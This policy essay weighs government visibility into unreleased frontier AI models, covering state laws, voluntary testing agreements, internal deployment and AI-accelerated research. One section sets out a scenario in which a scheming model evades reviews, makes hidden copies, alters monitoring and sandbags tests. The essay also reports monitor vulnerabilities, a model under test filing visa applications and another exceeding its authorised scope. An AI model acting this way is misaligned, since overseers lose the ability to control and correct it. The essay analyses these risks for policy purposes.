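# The Case For and Against Government Visibility into Frontier AI Models Before Public Release

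## What governments can see today before a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often run a new one internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public, and some are never released. Government visibility is a government's ability to learn about these models through notices, reports, test results or direct access. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on it since September 2025. Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and the US federal government mostly does too.

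An unreleased model may be in training, in use by its developer's staff, shared with a few partners, or shelved. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, including for its own research, whether or not the public can also use it. The version that staff use may differ a good deal from the one customers later get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies running "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and giving internal systems permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs.

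Visibility alone does not let a government stop a model from being released or used. Pre-approval, also called licensing or preclearance, is a rule that forbids a company to release or use a model until the government permits it. Either can exist without the other. An agency might read every test result but have no say over release, or it might issue permits based only on a form.

### Forms of visibility, from weakest to strongest

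- Notice that a model exists. The company tells an agency that it is training or running a model above some size, and little more.
- Written risk summaries. The company describes which dangers it looked for and how serious it judged them to be.
- Incident reports. The company describes something that went wrong, usually within a fixed number of hours or days.
- Test results. The company hands over the methods and scores of its capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or helping to make a weapon.
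- Model access. Outside testers query or examine the model themselves. They need not hold a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever copies them to run it.
- Resident evaluators. Outside testers work inside the company, with continuing access to its models, staff and records.

The ranking runs from what a government must take most on trust to what it must take least. The company writes the document in the first four cases, while outsiders investigate for themselves in the last two. The order is rough, because an agency may learn more from an incident report about a model that evaded its controls than from a table of scores. None of the three state laws provides for resident evaluators, but Kwon and Casper point to a counterpart in nuclear power, where US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

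### From the first training run to release

A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that begins to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a "large frontier developer" in all three states. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts only a handful of models that big so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

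No state law requires a company to announce a model when training starts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require companies to publish a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, lists what the framework must cover, including how the company assesses risk from internal use and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework describes procedures and need not refer to any particular model.

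New York and Illinois will add a register of frontier developers on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Although this wording resembles a licence, neither act sets out grounds on which the agency could refuse a statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, though both agencies prescribe the contents of the form and could ask for more. As the acts stand, the agencies will know which companies build frontier models but not which models they have. The EU's AI Act goes further, because Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European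 Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will.

The next duty arises when staff start to use the model. SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. New York and Illinois use the same definition and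 also make quarterly reports the default. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, whereas the other two states must agree to the change. Because the duty covers "any" assessment, the company decides what to assess and how, within a framework that it wrote itself.

Developers have less time to report critical safety incidents, with a limit of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a report to the appropriate police or public safety authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts in itself only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or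 monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large ones.

All of this goes to state agencies. California and Illinois expressly allow their agencies to share incident reports with the federal government. Only New York's act also allows this for the summaries about internal use, so federal officials will have one clear legal route to those summaries, starting in January.

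Then the company lets some partners try the model. The three acts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but they exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A preview therefore counts as deployment if a bank or a software firm puts the model to work, even though the public has not seen it, but not if the partners are only testing it. Before deployment "or concurrently with" it, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A state may therefore first read those results on the same day as the customers do. If the company shelves the model after internal use, it never has to publish the report.

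### Voluntary agreements and the federal demand

Governments that test models before release do so by agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express, and in the autumn of 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Events that autumn also showed how much this access depends on others' goodwill. In September AISI published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The press then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review, and that it had withdrawn the request by mid-October. Narayan said he was confident of continued access, but added that a country that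 relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body. In August 2024, its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements, also voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

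President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reporting on models above a compute threshold. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois later chose the same threshold. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025. The federal measures that followed were mostly voluntary, including Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which lets the director of the National Security Agency determine which models it covers. As of November 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would make such measures mandatory, according to an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

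Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary measure, on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The Associated Press listed the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which give information to people the company appoints (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026).

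The tone changed ten days later. Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the force was demanding incident reports from AI companies. The force was responding to 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model under test had submitted through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and said that no system had been compromised. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises the demand as requiring all AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, as a national security obligation, with no enforcement mechanism or penalty specified.

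This demand is probably not a legal duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But according to MeriTalk, Clayton cited the visa episode on 17 October as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests he did not think reporting was already mandatory. The force's recommendations are due in early February 2027 if the 120 days run from its creation. Still, the demand is wider than the state laws in one respect. On the facts reported, the visa applications would not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and there was no sign that the model had deceived Anthropic.

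The table is current as of 4 December 2026. The start dates for Illinois come from the act, except the incident reporting date of 1 January 2027, which comes from Carahsoft, a government technology vendor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Instrument and status | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
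|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Internal use by a large developer; a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state; internal use; an incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Disclosure statement beforehand, then every two years; summaries every three months or as agreed; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
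| Illinois SB 315, registration and incident reports from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; also the attorney general for incidents and audits | Disclosure statement beforehand, then yearly; summaries every three months or as agreed; incidents within 72 hours | As in New York |
| CAISI agreements, voluntary | The company's consent | CAISI | None in law | None |
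| AISI agreements, voluntary | The company's consent | AISI | None in law | None |
| White House Accord, signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | The company's signature | External auditor and board committee | None reported | None |
| Super Intelligence Force demand, 9 October 2026 | A security incident involving a company's model | Federal government | None reported | None specified |

### Gaps in the rules for internal use

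In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined how SB 53, RAISE, the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, and a pending federal bill treated internal deployment. They use the term for systems available only inside the organisation that developed them, so it excludes models that both staff and the public use.

SB 53 and RAISE require a company's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither act defines "extensively" by hours, users, or reliance on the model's work. The duty to send quarterly summaries narrows this gap because it applies to internal use whether or not that use is extensive. RAISE also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, but an unreleased model has no such users, and one that stays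 in a data centre outside New York could fall outside RAISE.

A second weakness is that assessments can quickly go out of date. An assessor can examine a particular version of a released product, but engineers can retrain an internal system every day, connect it to new tools or split it into variants. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model assessed in January and altered daily through February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, but if the company classed each alteration as immaterial, it owed no new disclosure. The European code ties reassessment to events such as an increase in computing power or access to more tools, rather than to dates, but it also leaves the company to judge whether a change is material.

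Even a report filed on time may be hard to check. Both state laws call for summaries rather than the underlying evaluation data, and neither gives the agency a way to verify them. Users, researchers and competitors provide other evidence about released models, but there is almost none for internal ones. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a model to establish jurisdiction, and needs jurisdiction to compel the company to disclose those facts. In Europe, they write, regulators of a purely internal system mainly receive the company's high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents, because the detailed Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. But they also read a recital in the Act as treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. That would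 cover most internal use and might make the detailed report due earlier. They acknowledge that key boundaries in the Act remain untested.

Their evidence is the wording of the rules, and they document no company that has exploited a gap. Outsiders cannot easily check whether any company has, because all three states exempt the internal-use summaries from public records requests.

Illinois has since passed a law requiring a yearly audit, which partly provides the verification that earlier writers found missing. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a step from transparency to verification. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. However, the audit covers compliance with the act's framework and reporting rules, and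 the auditor need not test any model. The state agency and the attorney general will receive the report with the developer's redactions, and the act gives them no right to the full version.

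## The argument from AI research done by unreleased AI

One argument for government visibility is that a frontier model may pose the greatest risk before its release, while the company that built it is using it to develop the next one. At that stage the model may work with the company's code, training data and computing power, and almost nobody outside the company can examine it. If the argument is right, a government that first looks at a model on release day has missed the most dangerous period.

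AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of building better AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how this could end in a loss of human control. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme outcomes were, but broadly agreed that they were possible and that preparation should start now.

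### How a model could shape its successor

Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that could do their work might earn the company more if used internally than if sold. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that goes from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They add that a leading company would have a reason to keep its best model to itself, because competitors can use anything it sells.

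Companies have already automated part of this work. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for future models, far more than he could have made himself. A machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers often start using a new model for such work before its public release.

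The work requires access that no customer has. A model that helps train its successor might read the company's unpublished research and the details of its security systems. It might also write the code that trains the next model, run experiments on the company's computing clusters and add its changes to the shared codebase. In 2025 the best practice was for a human engineer to review such code before it was added, but Stix and colleagues expected models to produce more code than engineers could review. They acknowledged that no public evidence showed which permissions companies gave their internal models, so this part of their account was conjecture. They also reasoned that a company has less incentive to make an internal system safe, since its reputation and sales depend on the version that customers use.

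With that access, a faulty model could affect the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists three ways this might happen if a model is misaligned or somebody has tampered with it: the model could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable weaknesses into code, or poison its successor's training data. A misaligned model has goals, and so behaviour, that depart from what its developers intended. Misalignment can arise because developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or because a model that behaves well in training behaves differently in new conditions. A fault that has entered the successor's training data may persist even after the company withdraws the model that put it there.

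### The loss-of-control scenario

The worst case that Stix and colleagues consider involves scheming, their term for an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In their illustration, a company gives an advanced system the broad mission of improving AI research. The system soon cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers give it harder projects, more computing power and more autonomy. It then meets obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who try to change its objective. Each time it works around one of these and gets results, training reinforces the behaviour. Over many rounds, the system becomes increasingly inclined to acquire resources, evade oversight and protect its objective.

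The system might then entrench itself by making hidden copies, gaining administrator rights in data centres, altering the monitoring software and sabotaging the safety research most likely to expose it. By the time anyone notices, copies could be running throughout the company and its partners, and the developers might be unable to regain control. Even a system with a harmless objective might do this, without malice or a fear of being switched off, because resources and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any long and complex task. Researchers call this idea the instrumental convergence hypothesis, and it is unproven. The direct evidence Stix and colleagues had in 2025 was that frontier models had shown "some forms of incompetent scheming" in controlled settings.

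The scenario also requires the company's monitoring to fail for a long time. Anthropic has since published figures on its own monitoring, which Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' more than one billion decisions, or more than 20,000 in total. Another program reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50.

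Unlike the system in the scenario, these agents are monitored, but nearly all of the monitoring is done by software, which has weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Government visibility would do little to uncover a model's hidden goal. A scheming system is hard to detect by definition, and an agency reading summaries would know less than the developers who had missed it. Test scores might also mislead the agency, because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The agency could still learn which permissions internal models have, how much of the training code a person reviews and how often the monitors step in. Those facts bear on the risk whether or not any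 particular model has a hidden goal, so they are more useful here than capability scores.

### How far behind a government would be

Visibility helps more with the speed of progress. Suppose a company's staff start using a model in January and the government first sees it at its release in May, four months later. If AI makes the company's research twice as fast over those four months, the government ends up eight months behind at the old pace. In general, the lag at the old pace is the delay multiplied by the speed-up.

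Release day is also when the government is best informed. If the company's next release comes three months later, then on the day before it the government's newest information will be seven months old. At double speed, that equals 14 months of progress at the old pace. Quarterly reports like those California requires could cut the wait to about three months, but that would still equal six months of progress at the old pace.

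Four months is a plausible delay. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. They also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Both cases are several years old.

They offer their own calculation, which they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate, of gains in algorithmic efficiency, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less computing power. They start from an estimate that efficiency grows threefold each year, and assume that an AI system raises this to ninefold. Ninefold growth is two successive threefold gains, so the company makes a year's progress in six months. They describe the system as tripling the rate of progress, but under these assumptions it doubles the pace. Tripling the pace would mean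 27-fold growth a year, and a year's progress in four months.

The calculation leaves out growth in computing power and assumes a constant speed-up. In the full scenario, the speed-up would increase because the company would replace each working model with a better one as soon as it could. That would also leave less time to test each model before it began work on the next. Outsiders might see few signs of this, because improving software doesn't require new data centres or large chip purchases. Toner and colleagues warn of a major strategic surprise, in which AI research accelerates greatly in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company.

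### Models that never reach release

A rule that takes effect at release does not cover a model that the company never releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

California requires developers to publish risk results when they deploy a model, but that duty never arose for GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI gave it to no outside party for use. The model was shelved because of poor test results, which are the results a government would most want to read. Staff can still use a model after its release is shelved. The state's quarterly summaries could cover that internal use, but only if OpenAI assessed its catastrophic risk.

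Some companies may keep a whole line of models private. Safe Superintelligence's founders have described it as a lab with one goal and one product, an AI system far more capable than people. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep every earlier model internal.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence that research has sped up is a study METR published on 5 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and to interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

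Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark results to estimate how much progress had sped up. METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties widened the range to 1.3 to 3. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development, though it was very unsure of that share. If these estimates are right, a four-month delay before release now hides nearly eight months of progress at the earlier pace, or six to eleven months across the confidence interval.

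METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. The two results are compatible, since METR's interval starts well below two and its study ran until the end of October, but together they make it hard to treat the doubling as established.

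Anthropic's most widely reported figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which rates research and development work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, an AI system completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Anthropic's Claude models had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work had reached AL5. These figures measure shares of work, not how much faster the research goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if those tasks rarely held up the rest.

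In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Other evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that people still limit the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process runs 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Doing half the work ten times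 as fast therefore makes the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast, and even if that half took no time, the process would be only twice as fast.

*Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (Business Today, 2026) reports that the hours worked by Anthropic's AI agents passed those worked by its people in March 2026, but the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

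Staff estimates are much higher than the measured pace. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, Diario Popular reports. An individual's output differs from a company's rate of progress, and Amdahl's law could account for much of the gap. But a regulator who took the employees' estimates as a measure of overall progress would badly overestimate it.

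### Why the forecasts differ

Toner and colleagues describe several ways the automation of AI research might proceed. In an "explosion", AI takes over more and more of the work and each improvement speeds up the next, so that a 20% gain in productivity grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold and more. In a "fizzle", AI also takes over more of the work, but each advance yields too little to sustain the next and capabilities level off. In the "Amdahl's law" scenario, some tasks are hard to automate and hold back the rest. In the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

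How much a four-month lag matters depends heavily on which of these scenarios is closest to the truth. In an explosion, a government could miss the whole change. In a fizzle, it would miss little. In the Amdahl case, progress would stay manageable, with people closely involved. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of the trend flattening. The company sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps improving and people still control the direction.

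The workshop's participants doubted that more data would settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. For example, when models have trouble using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress might see a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress would blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict rapid improvement once engineers fix it.

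Participants also disagreed about what would happen once AI could do all AI research. Some thought such a system would be good at nearly everything else. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could have much effect on fields such as medicine or manufacturing. If they are right, governments would have some time to respond even after AI research was fully automated, and learning about a model only at release would do less harm than the argument assumes. The delay would protect less against the loss-of-control scenario, in which the harm begins on the company's own computers.

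The case for visibility therefore does not depend on predicting an explosion. Participants who disagreed about the forecast still agreed that better indicators would be valuable. One indicator they considered fairly easy to collect was the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. A government that knew this gap would at least know how outdated its knowledge of the frontier was.

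### Who measures the pace

Almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the direct evidence has to come from inside companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled its automation index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic noted that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

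Outside reviewers have criticized this kind of self-assessment. METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation, and METR itself reported such a speed-up six months later. The risk report and the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither applied to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

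METR's November study went much further, but Anthropic chose to allow it and could redact the published version. According to Diario Popular, the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in supporting its conclusions, and METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. His objection is to publication, so it has less force against a confidential report to a government that can keep the information secret.

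Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees' own. That plan is voluntary too, and Toner and colleagues observe that a company may selectively share information that supports a story it wants to tell investors. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while METR carried out the study. Toner and colleagues also found that California's SB 53 and the European code of practice did little to reveal how far companies had automated their research. A company could file every quarterly summary without telling California whether its research had doubled in speed.

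## The argument from national security surprise

Even if AI research never speeds up, a new model can cause strategic surprise, in which a government learns of a decisive capability too late to prepare for it. Suppose a model makes it far easier to break into the computers of banks or power companies. If officials first learn this from a product launch or an attack, they have lost the time they could have used to prepare.

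In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the United States and allied governments were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. He added that a country that falls behind will find it much harder to catch up. He was talking about keeping a lead over adversaries, but a government can plan around that lead only if it knows what its own companies have built.

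Supporters of government visibility doubt that it is enough for a company to warn banks and software makers without involving any government. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that developers "have limited insight into national security risks". A developer can measure how well its model finds software flaws, but it rarely knows which systems a hostile state is trying to enter.

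### Three uses of early knowledge

The first use is patching flaws in critical systems before attackers find them. Defenders need the model itself or a list of the flaws it has found. An agency told only that the model exists could warn operators but could not tell them what to fix.

Early knowledge also helps a government judge what rivals may soon have, and test results may be enough for this purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* cites estimates that China's leading models are roughly three to eight months behind the most advanced American ones. An unreleased American model therefore previews what China might have within a year. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition"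 among the agreements' purposes.

Finally, a government can plan for the theft of a company's model, which would remove the rival's delay. To do that, officials need to know what a thief could do with the model and how well the company guards it. At present they might not even hear of a theft, because the state laws require a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with its Claude models by three Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Distillation requires access to the model, so a model is much less exposed to it before release.

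### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

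*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested the model. They gave it a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked it to find a security flaw, and let it work alone. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

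In March, Anthropic wrote that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attack code only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A government that relied on what Anthropic published in March would have been badly out of date in April.

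Anthropic also had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these abilities, which Carlini and colleagues say emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival that builds a better coding model might therefore acquire them without trying. A rule under which companies reported only models built for hacking would not have covered Mythos Preview.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will later let readers confirm what it had found. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* judged the model a step up from earlier ones, though Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude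 Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

Anthropic first gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had used it for several weeks before the announcement. Their task was to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before similar models became widely available.

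They soon found more flaws than they could fix. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that the main limits are now confirming that flaws are real, maintainers' capacity, and how fast users can install patches, rather than finding flaws. It also notes that Anthropic published a progress update in May without the underlying data, so outsiders cannot measure how much safer the software became.

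Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* that patching is slow because developers have to test each fix, and the people who run the affected systems must then test it again. A faulty fix can itself bring systems down, as a CrowdStrike update did at airports in 2024. The paper also points out that Anthropic's partners were among the best-equipped organisations in the world, while many hospitals, utilities and port authorities lack the staff to use such a model even if they receive it. It proposes a government-backed effort to decide who needs help first, turn models into usable tools and send engineers to install them. Such an effort takes time to organise, which is an argument for telling governments early.

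### How Mythos changed US policy

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives about Mythos, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The paper also reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, later floated a licensing scheme like the one for new medicines. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some other officials favoured giving the government first access to new models without letting it block their release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a third plan, for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments.

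President Trump cancelled the signing of a first order on 21 May, after technology executives and some of his advisers objected. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, asks companies to share certain models voluntarily for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft.

Observers disagree about how much Mythos changed the administration's policy. CIO Dive calls the order a striking about-face for a president who had rescinded his predecessor's reporting rule on his first day in office. CSIS concludes that concern about Mythos changed the administration's overall approach very little. Mythos clearly changed what officials wanted to see, but they did not legally require companies to show it to them.

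### What a few weeks can buy

R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes an AI system that could turn software flaws into attacks on hospitals, banks and electricity networks before anyone had time to fix them. In the order's scenario, an adversary obtains such a model before defenders do. Officials want to use the weeks before release to secure American systems.

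Thirty days is too short for most of that work. After about a month of searching with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that fewer than 1% of its findings had been fully patched. Their disclosure policy lets them wait up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before publishing the details. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges companies and agencies to harden their defences within the next few months, which is ambitious but still longer than the order's window. A month is enough, however, for an agency to run the model against its most important networks, decide which operators to warn first and find people to help them.

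The value of that month depends on how attackers get the same ability. If they must wait for a Chinese model three to eight months behind the American release, defenders already have that long to prepare, and a month's notice adds between an eighth and a third to that time. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag by about eight months. But if attackers get around the safeguards on the publicly released model, they can use it on the first day, and defenders have only the month before release to prepare.

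Notifying the government when internal use begins would help more. If staff use a model for four months before its release, as in the previous section's example, the government would have seven to twelve months before the Chinese equivalent arrived.

Some of the security problems have little to do with any one model. Cairncross himself said that AI had exposed problems latent for decades, and an FBI official at the same conference said that basic security practices were the answer. An agency that has put off this work for years will not finish it in an extra month. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that attention to frontier models may lead to neglect of measures such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing.

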